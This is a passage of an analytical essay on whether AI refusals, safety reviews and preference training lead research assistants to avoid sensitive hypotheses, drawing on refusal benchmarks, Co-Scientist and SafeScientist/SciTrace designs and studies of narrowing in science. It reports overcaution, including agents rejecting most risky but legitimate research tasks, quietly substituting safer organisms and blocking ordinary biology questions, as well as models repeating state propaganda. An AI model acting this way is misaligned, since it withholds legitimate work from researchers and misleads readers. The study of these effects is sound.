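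An assistant would therefore describe these professors accurately if it answered "psychologists disagree" rather than calling either side settled. The professors' views are only a rough guide to the evidence because, as Young notes, some may have been commenting outside their expertise. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI models on the ten statements.

An AI assistant may be more willing to reach a conclusion when a literature search gives it papers from both sides of a dispute than when it answers from memory. *MillStone* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 declined to take sides on some controversial issues, but no longer declined when given balanced arguments for both positions. Many of the issues were policy debates, such as gun control, so the result may not carry over to empirical questions.

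The origin of COVID-19 shows how much the exact question matters. The AI company Opper asked six models whether someone had created the virus in a laboratory, and all six concluded that nobody had. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast added that a natural virus might have leaked from a laboratory. Evidence against an engineered virus is not evidence against such a leak. An assistant that treated the two hypotheses as a single "lab theory" would underplay the leak, even if everything it said about an engineered virus was true.

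### Where the developer is based

A model's answers on sensitive subjects can also depend on the developer's country. The best evidence concerns politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the five models from the United States refused at most 2.8%.

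The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some of their errors would mislead a reader more than a refusal would. One answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, a Japanese scientist.

These results fit China's published rules. Since August 2023, the government has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must screen their models for illegal content and retrain them to prevent it, and many must pass a security assessment before release. A developer elsewhere could produce a milder effect with a much less controversial rule, such as telling its model to follow expert consensus on scientific questions. The model would then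 give minority hypotheses less space, even if nobody at the company was worried about offence.

The effects of such rules can extend beyond their targets. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* tested Chinese models on questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The topic triggered this messaging even when the question had nothing to do with China. Similarly, a model that had learned to be careful about ethnicity could also hedge on ethnic differences in drug response.

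This influence also affects American models. In June 2025, the American Security Project's *Sentinel Brief* reported that chatbots available in the United States repeated Chinese government propaganda on certain topics, in both Chinese and English. When asked in English about the origin of COVID-19, one of the test questions, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok acknowledged the mainstream scientific theories, according to Tech-Now's *How AI Chatbots Are Echoing Chinese State Propaganda*.

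Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, measured the effect of language more carefully. They gave each model pairs of opposite statements, for example that a US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reverse. Any tendency to agree with every statement cancels out across the pair, leaving only the model's real leaning. All 11 models, including five from the United States, leaned further towards China's position in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 on a scale from −2 to 2. Asking in Portuguese instead of English produced a shift about a seventh as large, so the main cause was probably something specific to Chinese.

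Other tests found a language effect. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. Scientists working in Chinese and English could therefore get different answers from the same model, although nobody has shown that this happens with ordinary scientific hypotheses.

### Caution, popularity or weak evidence

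An assistant might give a hypothesis one heavily qualified sentence in a long report because its developer trained it to be careful with the subject, because most of the text it learned from ignores or dismisses the hypothesis, or because the evidence is weak. The reader can't tell which from the sentence alone, and the remedy depends on the cause. Relaxing the safety training could correct excessive caution but would not remove a bias in the training data. If the evidence is weak, the sentence is accurate and needs no correction.

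An AI literature search could underplay a contested hypothesis simply because other views are more popular. The Decoder's *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds* describes an argument by Jim Waldo and Soline Boussard, who compare language models to crowdsourcing. A model learns that "green" usually follows "grass is" without learning what colour a lawn is. A model trained this way would tend to repeat the majority view even without safety training.

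The language effect also suggests that training data matters. A *Nature* study reported by Osmonbekov (2026) found that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. This would help explain the shift that Guey and colleagues found in American models, since US companies presumably did not train their models to favour Beijing when users write in Mandarin.

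Evidence about deliberate training is harder to find. Pan and Xu offer the most useful comparisons. The developer's country made a much larger difference than the language of the question, which suggests that training data isn't the whole explanation. The difference between Chinese and other models was also much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the 2023 rules, had the lowest refusal rate of the four. Together, these comparisons make the rules a likely cause, though Pan and Xu caution that their observational study can't prove it.

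Attempts to remove political restrictions have had mixed results. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes an open DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. But in tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove their political slant. Both results could be right if some of the slant comes from data and some from later training.

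Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report one of the few direct checks on training in science in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They found that models seldom propose that an expected effect is absent. Training models to please users was one possible cause, so the team compared base models, which have learned only from text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The base models did not consistently propose more of these "no effect" hypotheses, so later training was not clearly to blame. However, the comparison covered instruction training in general, and hypotheses of no effect are not usually offensive.

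Later training might even help unfashionable papers. Jinadu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may have been less influenced by prestige because they had more extensive training, including safety training. They did not test this, and the strongest models differ from the small open-weight ones in many other ways.

To isolate the effect of safety training on literature searches, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without that training, using pairs of hypotheses with equally strong evidence, one that people find offensive and one that they don't. No such test appears to exist for contested scientific hypotheses. Independent researchers would struggle to run one on the leading commercial models, because the companies rarely give outsiders a version from before safety training.

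## Do AI hypothesis generators avoid risky ideas?

Some AI hypothesis generators avoid risky ideas by design, using a safety review that can reject a research goal or remove a hypothesis before the user sees it. Training could also make a model less likely to propose risky ideas, although no published study appears to have measured this.

### Inside Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, based on Google's Gemini model, that propose hypotheses and compare them in simulated debates. Google first described it in February 2025. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announced a version for individual researchers, called Hypothesis Generation.

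Suppose a microbiologist uses the tool to ask why a strain of hospital bacteria survives a new antibiotic. Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation* explains that the tool begins with an interview about the problem, the areas to explore and any constraints on the methods. A generation agent then proposes hypotheses based on published papers and data. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so the system explores a wide range of them. A reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer, checking whether each hypothesis is correct, novel and of good quality.

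The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament. A ranking agent compares two at a time, sometimes through a simulated debate, and adjusts their Elo ratings, a system used in chess in which a win earns more points against a strong opponent than against a weak one. An evolution agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses, while a meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses and passes them to the other agents as feedback. A run can take several hours. At the end, the microbiologist gets a summary and a ranked list of ideas, which the tool sorts into "High Potential" and "Non-Viable".

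In the 2025 design, the system checks the research goal before the loop starts and rejects it if it seems unsafe. If the goal passes, the system reviews each hypothesis inside the loop and keeps unsafe ones out of the tournament. The user never sees those hypotheses, so the microbiologist would know if the system had rejected the goal but not if it had removed a hypothesis.

Google has published less about safety review in the 2026 version. Google DeepMind commissioned independent tests of whether the system could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then developed classifiers that flag unethical research goals and limit unsafe information. It gives no figure for how often the classifiers flag legitimate goals. Google's help page doesn't mention any record of removed hypotheses, and its policy on intended use doesn't list the kinds of goals the tool rejects. Users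 would struggle to learn this by trial and error, because runs are slow and each user can have only three standard runs and one advanced run in progress at once.

The tournament could also disadvantage risky hypotheses that had passed every safety check. If the ranking agent picks the less alarming of two equally good hypotheses 60% of the time, that preference corresponds to a lead of about 70 points on the usual Elo scale. A slight preference could grow from one round to the next, because the evolution agent builds on the top-ranked hypotheses and the meta-review feedback describes what tends to win. The microbiologist might still find the losing hypothesis near the bottom of the list, but could not easily tell whether it lost because the evidence was weak or because it sounded dangerous.

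This is a possibility, not a finding about Co-Scientist, but AI models judge hypotheses poorly enough that even a small preference of this kind could matter. Bao and colleagues asked models which of two hypotheses was more novel and compared their answers with ratings from scientists whose papers had inspired the hypotheses. The models agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their choices also shifted when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. Co-Scientist's judges may do better, since the system devotes most of its computing to checking hypotheses against papers and data.

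### Research agents with a safety review

Two academic teams have reported rejection rates for their own research agents. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that develops an idea through a discussion between several AI experts, uses simulated laboratory tools and drafts a paper. A monitor first screens each request by combining LLaMA-Guard, a general safety classifier, with a checker that labels requests "pass", "warning" or "reject". The warning label is for research that is risky but still worth exploring. Other monitors follow the discussion and tool use, and an ethics reviewer checks the finished paper.

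When Zhu's team tested SafeScientist on 20 risky biology tasks, it rejected 90% of them. Two other research agents, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's AI Scientist, rejected 15% and none. Without the monitor at the start, SafeScientist also rejected none, but an AI judge still gave its papers an average safety score of 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for each of the other two agents. Its remaining safeguards had presumably changed what it wrote, an effect that counting refusals would not measure.

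Zhu and colleagues conclude that their safeguards did not reduce the quality of the research, but they have little evidence for this. They gave every rejected task the top safety score and left it out of the quality average. An agent that rejected everything would therefore have scored perfectly on safety. SafeScientist accepted only two tasks in this test, so its quality scores are averages over those two.

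*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended SafeScientist so that the agent assesses safety at every stage, from the first idea to the final review. The agent assigns one of five risk levels and carries the highest level reached into later stages. A warning about an idea therefore still applies when the agent plans experiments and writes the paper, and a later finding that the work is harmless can't lower the overall level.

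The team compared seven agents on high-risk research tasks. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, they got these results:

| Agent | High-risk tasks rejected |
|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0% |
| ResearchTown | 5% |
| CycleResearcher | 12% |
| AI Co-Scientist | 20% |
| Agent Laboratory | 22% |
| SafeScientist | 90% |
| SciTrace | 95% |

The 20% for Co-Scientist is not a figure for Google's product, which runs on Gemini. GPT-4o on its own rejected none of the tasks, so nearly all of SciTrace's rejections came from the safeguards the researchers added. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a similar agent built on one of today's stricter models might reject more.

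High rejection rates were the aim because all 240 research tasks in the benchmark carry some risk, but a risky task can still be legitimate. Zhu's team divided the tasks equally among four sources of risk: openly harmful intentions, concealed harmful intentions, well-meant research that could accidentally cause harm, and work that is hazardous to carry out, such as contact with infectious patients. Even if SciTrace rejected every task with a harmful intention, a 95% overall rate would mean that it also rejected at least 90% of the rest. A university safety committee would probably approve some of those with precautions. The benchmark has no harmless tasks, so it can't show how often either agent rejects ordinary research.

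SciTrace can also redirect an agent instead of stopping it. Compared with SafeScientist, it refused 5.9 percentage points more often and redirected the agent to a safer alternative 12.2 points more often. In one biology task, the agent searched a database of pathogen genomes, looked up genes for antibiotic resistance and then requested a prediction of a protein's structure. SciTrace blocked the last step and directed the agent to an organism that doesn't cause disease. In the team's illustration, the substitute is *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium that laboratories often study in its place.

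Such a substitution may be sensible, since few laboratories can work with tuberculosis safely. But it can also replace the hypothesis. A mutation that makes the tuberculosis bacterium resistant may have no counterpart in its relative, so an experiment on the substitute could leave the original question open. The NIH grantee who thought the suggested changes could amount to a different project faced a similar problem. When an agent makes the substitution, the user still gets a finished study, so a survey of refusals would miss it.

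### How training makes an idea rare

Training can make a model propose fewer risky ideas even if its ideas are never reviewed and it never refuses a request. In preference training, a developer collects judgements of a model's answers from people or other AI models and turns them into a score, called the reward. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. If answers on dangerous or offensive subjects tend to get lower rewards, the model will produce fewer of them.

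A model that pursued the reward at any cost could lose much of what it learned earlier. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If π₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, π(*y*) is its probability after training and *r*(*y*) is its reward, training tries to maximise

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)].

The sums run over all possible answers. The first is the average reward, and the second measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

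*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This condition gives

log π(*y*) = log π₀(*y*) + *r*(*y*) ÷ β + a constant,

and taking exponentials of both sides gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β).

The trained probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its original probability times exp(reward ÷ β). The constant of proportionality only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is much older than chatbots, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call the same distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

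Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the original model's ideas about a subject are of a risky type, that these get 1 point less reward than the others, and that β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of a risky idea by exp(−1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.135. The odds fall from 0.111 (10 to 90) to 0.015, so the share of risky ideas falls from 10% to about 1.5%.

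A scientist who asked the original model for 20 ideas, one at a time, would have an 88% chance of getting at least one of the risky type (1 − 0.9²⁰). After training, the chance would fall to about 26%. The trained model would still answer all 20 requests, and every idea could be good.

The table shows how the result depends on the size of the penalty, with β still at 0.5.

| Penalty | Odds multiplied by | Share after training | Chance of at least one in 20 ideas |
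|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 3.9% | 55% |
| 1 | 0.135 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.2% | 4% |

It is hard to say which row is closest to a real assistant, because the effect depends on the penalty divided by β, and outsiders generally know neither number for the leading commercial models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained a small open model with values of β between 0.001 and 0.3. At 0.3, a 1-point penalty would reduce the risky type's share from 10% to 0.4%, and at 0.001 it would practically eliminate it. But developers choose their own reward scales, so a 1-point penalty may be large in one system and small in another.

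The real penalty on a legitimate hypothesis could be close to zero. The people who judge the answers might object only to instructions for causing harm, and not to a hypothesis about how a virus enters cells. Scientists also tend to ask for a list of ideas instead of making 20 separate requests, and a model that avoids repeating itself within a list will include some of the rarer types. Users can also ask for risky hypotheses directly.

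Repeated training would make the effect larger because the penalties add up. If a developer trains the resulting model again with the same penalty, the risky type falls from 1.5% to 0.2%. Real training can also fail to produce the ideal mix of answers that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small and a model can't reproduce that mix exactly, training tends to concentrate on fewer and fewer high-scoring answers. Harmless types of idea could then disappear too. The prediction concerns training in which each answer is either valid or invalid, and it doesn't include an estimate of the effect's size.

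### How varied AI ideas are

If training removes some types of idea, a model's suggestions may become more alike. In the largest test of this in science, Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the central puzzle and background from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The models had to propose hypotheses without seeing the ones in the papers. The 19 chat models that don't reason before answering produced very similar hypotheses. The seven reasoning models produced more varied ones, which did not differ significantly in variety from the human authors' hypotheses.

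In this test, therefore, only the non-reasoning models showed low variety, and the strongest current assistants are reasoning models. This also complicates the idea that training after the initial stage always narrows a model's output, because developers typically give reasoning models more of that training.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) noted that earlier studies had found a loss of variety in research ideas, essays and art, but had not compared models with one another. *IDEAFix* (2026) made such a comparison and found that models from various providers converged on similar solutions to general creative tasks, with a heavy emphasis on digital technology. If the same happens with hypotheses, a scientist who switches models to get a second opinion may get a similar hypothesis.

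Some of the similarity between AI-generated ideas comes from the question the models are given. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) includes ideas that several research agents produced from the same call for papers on using AI agents for science. ResearchAgent and Agent Laboratory both proposed systems of cooperating agents, as many human researchers would have done. Models can also repeat old ideas. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), AI Scientist's developers acknowledge that some of the system's ideas may be reinventions and describe detecting these as an open problem.

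Researchers disagree about the main cause of low variety. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites seven works from 2023 to 2025 to argue that it is post-training, meaning everything a developer does after a model has learned from text, including preference training and safety training. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity to base models, which are models before post-training. If these are already alike because they learned from much the same text, changing the safety training would not make them very different.

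### Ways to restore variety

Asking for more varied ideas is the easiest remedy, but the added variety can be superficial. In *IDEAFix*, some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas remained similar to one another. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, found the same problem in mathematics exercises and essay feedback. Without special prompts, the models' texts were 78% more similar to one another in wording than texts by people, and 51% more similar in meaning. Additional training and prompts that asked for diversity mostly changed surface features and introduced few new kinds of work for students. A scientist could likewise get 20 hypotheses that mention different genes but rely on the same mechanism.

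Developers can also preserve variety during training by raising β, though the model sometimes solves far fewer problems as a result. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, a β of 0.3 kept the diversity score on a task called PantryPlan at 0.93, about where it had started, and the model still solved the task well. On a task called MathIR, however, the model found a correct answer within eight attempts only 21% of the time. Another method, in which the model rehearses different correct solutions it found earlier in training, reached 82% on MathIR but kept less diversity.

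*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that a good but rare outcome gets a larger reward. In the basic form of this method, the trained model produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. If a model starts with ten equally common types of idea, and nine score 2 points while the risky type scores 1, the risky type would end up with about 5% of the ideas, compared with 1.5% under ordinary preference training with β at 0.5. It would still be half as common as each of the others, and a developer would have to change the scores to restore its original 10% share.

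### Low variety and avoidance

No published study appears to have measured how often AI systems propose hypotheses on sensitive subjects compared with ordinary ones. In Anthropic's test, its scientists preferred hypotheses from Mythos to those from Opus about 80% of the time, but they were comparing quality. Bao and colleagues compared fields and found that scientists rated the models' hypotheses lowest in the social sciences, where many subjects are contested. The differences were small, and the team suspects they arise from the number of competing theories in those fields. Ratings of the hypotheses a model produced also can't show which ones it left out.

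Researchers who study hypothesis generation sometimes exclude sensitive subjects on purpose. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) covers mainstream machine learning and does not target hazardous fields, partly because the technology could speed up harmful research. This precaution is reasonable, but a test without risky subjects can't detect whether a model avoids them. The paper also notes that a proposal can be valuable even if it doesn't resemble later publications. A tool that learned only to predict publications would reproduce a field's existing gaps.

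The variety of a model's hypotheses is a poor substitute for the missing measurement of whether it avoids sensitive ones. A model might be able to produce 100 kinds of hypothesis, ten of them sensitive. If training narrows the range evenly to 20 kinds, two of them sensitive, variety falls by 80% but the sensitive share stays at 10%. If training instead removes only the ten sensitive kinds, variety falls by just 10%, even though the model now avoids sensitive hypotheses completely.

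Models seldom propose no-effect hypotheses, yet Bao and colleagues found that the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as people's overall. No-effect hypotheses appeared in only 0.8% of the papers they studied, and even when the human authors had proposed one, no model did so in 90.6% of cases. Because these hypotheses are rare, leaving them out barely affects the average. A gap in virology or in research on group differences could be just as hard to see.

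Because of this gap, a model can also neglect a controversial hypothesis without being cautious about it. For example, the economist Roland Fryer reported a controversial finding of no racial differences in police shootings. A model that failed to suggest this hypothesis might be avoiding the subject of race, or it might propose too few hypotheses that predict no difference. Bao and colleagues consider publication bias a possible cause of the shortage, because scientists often leave such results unpublished.

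Any test of avoidance must account for how rare a hypothesis already was. Some sensitive hypotheses are scarce in the training data, so anything that makes a model favour common answers would make it suggest them even less often. The fairest test compares them with harmless hypotheses that were equally rare before safety training. If both became rarer to the same degree, the model is just favouring common answers. A larger drop for the sensitive ones would be evidence of avoidance, but finding it requires a coverage audit.

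## Would avoidance by tools add up to neglect across science?

Whether refusals, weaker answers and omissions reduce research on a topic depends on how many of its researchers rely on AI tools, how much less they do without help, and how many can get help elsewhere. A simple model multiplies the three:

fall in work on a topic = *u* × *d* × *s*.

Here *u* is the share of the topic's researchers who rely on the tools, *s* is the share of those users who find no substitute when a tool doesn't help, and *d* is the average proportional drop in that last group's work on the topic. If 60% of researchers rely on the tools, 30% of them find no substitute, and their work on the topic drops by half, total work on the topic falls by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%.

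The 9% fall is relative to a world where the tools help with this topic as readily as with any other. If such evenhanded tools would leave the topic's share of research unchanged, and the topic is a small part of its field, *R* is about 0.91.

### Estimating the three factors

| Factor | Value in the example | Current evidence | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance (*u*) | 0.6 | Surveys in which 58% to 85% of scientists use AI | Ask a topic's researchers which steps of a project they could not easily do without AI |
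| Drop in work (*d*) | 0.5 | Analogies only | Compare researchers' output before and after a safeguard changes |
| No substitute (*s*) | 0.3 | Tests showing that other models answer | Follow researchers after a refusal and record what they do next |

The surveys probably overstate reliance, because a virologist who uses AI only to polish English loses nothing when a model refuses to discuss viruses.

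Of the three, we know least about the drop in work. AI saves scientists about seven hours a week, so losing it would take a researcher from 47 hours' worth of work to 40, a drop of about 15%. For the average drop to reach 50%, about 41% of the researchers left without help would have to abandon the topic while the rest lost 15%. That share seems high, given that after politicians attacked NIH grants in 2003, 17% of the researchers who answered a survey had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. If 17% abandoned the topic here, the average drop, *d*, would be about 0.29 and the fall about 5%.

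Another rough check comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins with no earlier structural information rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with known structures. Taking that kind of help away would cut the research by 13 to 29%. Without earlier structural information, few researchers can have had a good substitute for AlphaFold, so this range is a rough estimate of *u* × *d*. With *s* at 0.3, the fall would be 4 to 9%.

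The comparison is loose, because a predicted structure can replace months in a laboratory, while an assistant's answer may replace an afternoon of reading. But it shows that researchers move towards a subject when a tool starts to help with it, which makes it more plausible that they would drift away from one the tools avoid.

### Switching to another model

The number of researchers who can find another model to help them depends less on how often models refuse than on whether they refuse the same requests. Suppose a researcher tries three models, and each refuses 30% of requests on a topic. All three models will refuse 2.7% of requests if their refusals are independent, but 30% if they refuse exactly the same ones.

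Weidener and colleagues grouped 18 models by which of their 141 protein-design requests each model refused. One group contained the four Claude models, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Most of these seven refused more often as the biological risk rose, though their overall refusal rates differed widely. Most of the other 11 refused few requests. GPT-5.5 was among those 11 despite refusing many, because its refusals did not follow the risk tiers.

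Switching to another model from the same company could be useless. When each request was tried five times and the majority result counted, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same result on all 141 requests. At the other extreme, DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with those of all four Claude models, but that correlation matters less to a researcher than how rarely R1 refused.

Across the whole test, 11 of the 19 models, from nine companies, refused fewer than 9% of requests. A researcher who tried a few of them would almost always get some answer, though it might be incomplete. On the dual-use requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped fully with only 16.2% and partially with another 64.3%, while DeepSeek V3.2 helped fully with 87.2%.

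The saponin question on bede.im, which Claude Opus 5.5 refused, gives some idea of how good the substitutes are. Joshua Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded the reports. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85% at their highest settings, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The other open-weight runs scored between 60% and 75%. DeepSeek's best report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents. Quick and the blogger chose the question partly because scientists have published little about how saponin works, so the models could not repeat a textbook.

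This test used one question and one judge, and the post does not mention blind grading. Still, it shows that a refusal by a leading model need not hold a researcher back much. The models also tended to make the same errors, such as repeating a claim that the method misses RNA viruses, based on a study that had not tested RNA. A researcher who switches models to check an answer could therefore get the same mistake again.

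Scientists also find ways around much broader restrictions. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used telltale words such as "delve" to detect ChatGPT's influence on preprints, and reports that by August 2023 ChatGPT use was higher in the blocked countries than elsewhere. This was also true among Asian countries where English is not an official language and demand for help with English was presumably high. These data are old, and a scientist who cannot open ChatGPT at all knows to look for a workaround.

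### When everyone uses the same models

Researchers look for a substitute only if they notice something is missing, so *s* could be close to 1 when an assistant leaves out a hypothesis. The drop in work would also be smaller on average, since specialists who already have the hypothesis in mind lose nothing. For everyone else, the effect depends on whether other laboratories' tools leave out the same hypothesis.

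Computer scientists call heavy reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that grow a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group of decision-makers, such as employers hiring staff, can do worse overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any of them would be alone.

Something similar can happen in research. Suppose five laboratories each choose between two hypotheses, one of which is right. If they choose independently and each picks the right one 60% of the time, there is about a 1% chance that none of them tests it (0.4⁵). If all five instead follow a shared assistant that picks the right one 70% of the time, each laboratory is more likely to be right, but the chance that none of them tests the right hypothesis rises to 30%.

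Different products can share a weakness if their developers use the same components. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested this on standard fairness benchmarks and found that systems sharing training data reliably produced more uniform outcomes, so the same people tended to lose out across systems. AI companies train on much the same public text, which suggests that their models could overlook the same hypotheses, but RefusalBench shows that safety rules differ more between companies.

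*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. It gives more weight to the objection that one algorithm is informationally worse than several. That objection is more relevant to science, because a hypothesis has no right to fair treatment, but a field learns less if every laboratory pursues the same hypotheses.

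### Has AI already narrowed science?

The most prominent evidence that AI affects the range of topics scientists study is a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI. The model agreed well with expert judgements and found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

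Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, the team converted each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of *n* papers at points *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they found the average point *c* and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper:

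knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖.

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers were crowding around popular problems rather than building new fields together.

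The 4.63% is the difference between two kinds of paper, not a reduction in the ground that science as a whole covers. AI papers were too small a share of the total to have caused a reduction of that size on their own. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

One reader of the blog Programmable Mutter, who works at Google DeepMind and so has an interest in the outcome, pointed out that the study's search for AI papers selects those that share technical vocabulary such as "neural network". Shared vocabulary would place these papers closer together in the 768-dimensional space even if their subjects were as varied as those of other papers. The same reader noted that papers citing AI research cover slightly more ground than papers citing other research, which looks more like widening. Another reader objected that the study counts decades-old statistical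 methods, such as logistic regression, as AI.

That broad definition also means that nobody can attribute the narrowing to safety training. The most common methods in the study include support vector machines, principal component analysis and image-recognition networks, none of which refuse requests or hedge about sensitive topics. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, and that a topic's popularity and funding priority explained almost nothing. They found a similar pattern for language models, but they call that part of the analysis preliminary.

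Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar result with 227 million works from 46 fields. They separated papers that used AI as a research method from those that only discussed it, and found that the papers using AI concentrated on fewer topics than other research did. This finding, too, is more about AI as a method of analysis than about AI assistants.

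Studies of language models offer less support for narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as varied as before. Computer science had been narrowing since well before ChatGPT. Health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022, but the trend was close to flat once the team removed 105 standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions.

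This is good evidence against a large, general narrowing, but it wouldn't reveal neglect of a small topic, because the team measured the average difference between two randomly chosen papers. If a topic made up 1% of a field and lost 9% of its papers, that average would barely change.

Researchers who write with language models may read more widely. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these researchers were 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited newer, less-cited work, whereas in tests AI tools favoured prestigious papers. One possible explanation is that curious people take up AI sooner. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) compared authors who used AI heavily in their writing with similar authors who used it little. The heavy users explored more widely, but they had already done so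 before language models were common.

The direction could also change as the tools improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited power makes familiar problems easier to solve, so scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel problems only once AI is powerful enough.

### How a small fall could grow

People might stop asking a model questions after it refuses some, in which case its refusal rate understates the loss. If a model refused 30% of a virologist's questions at random, and the virologist gave up on it after the first refusal, the virologist would get about two answers on average, even though the model would have answered 70% of later questions. With a 5% refusal rate, the average would be 19 answers.

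Real users seem more patient than that, judging by *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, though these are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post. The first poster, a biomedical researcher, had complained about blocked protocols a year earlier and still subscribed, but was considering cancelling. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether acidity inside cells changes during infection with an enterovirus. The system blocked the answer, and the virologist reported being forced to switch to other AI services. A diabetes researcher planned to go back to Claude. None of them mentioned giving up a research question.

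Fear of being flagged could be harder to detect, because frightened people are unlikely to post about it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). A scientist with a legitimate dual-use project might read this and decide not to risk being flagged too. This worry is reasonable, because researchers censored themselves after earlier controversies in which nobody lost a grant. But nobody appears to have measured whether scientists avoid questions because an AI company might be watching.

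A fall in research could also make later tools worse. Fewer papers on a topic leave less for an assistant to retrieve and less for the next model to learn from, so the topic gets weaker help and loses more work. If *f* is the initial fall and each percentage point of lost work causes another *k* points through weaker tools, the total fall is

*F* = *f* ÷ (1 − *k*), for *k* below 1.

If *f* is 9%, the total is 11.25% when *k* is 0.2 and 18% when *k* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *k*, but Hao and colleagues found that AI research is concentrated where data are plentiful, which suggests that *k* is above zero.

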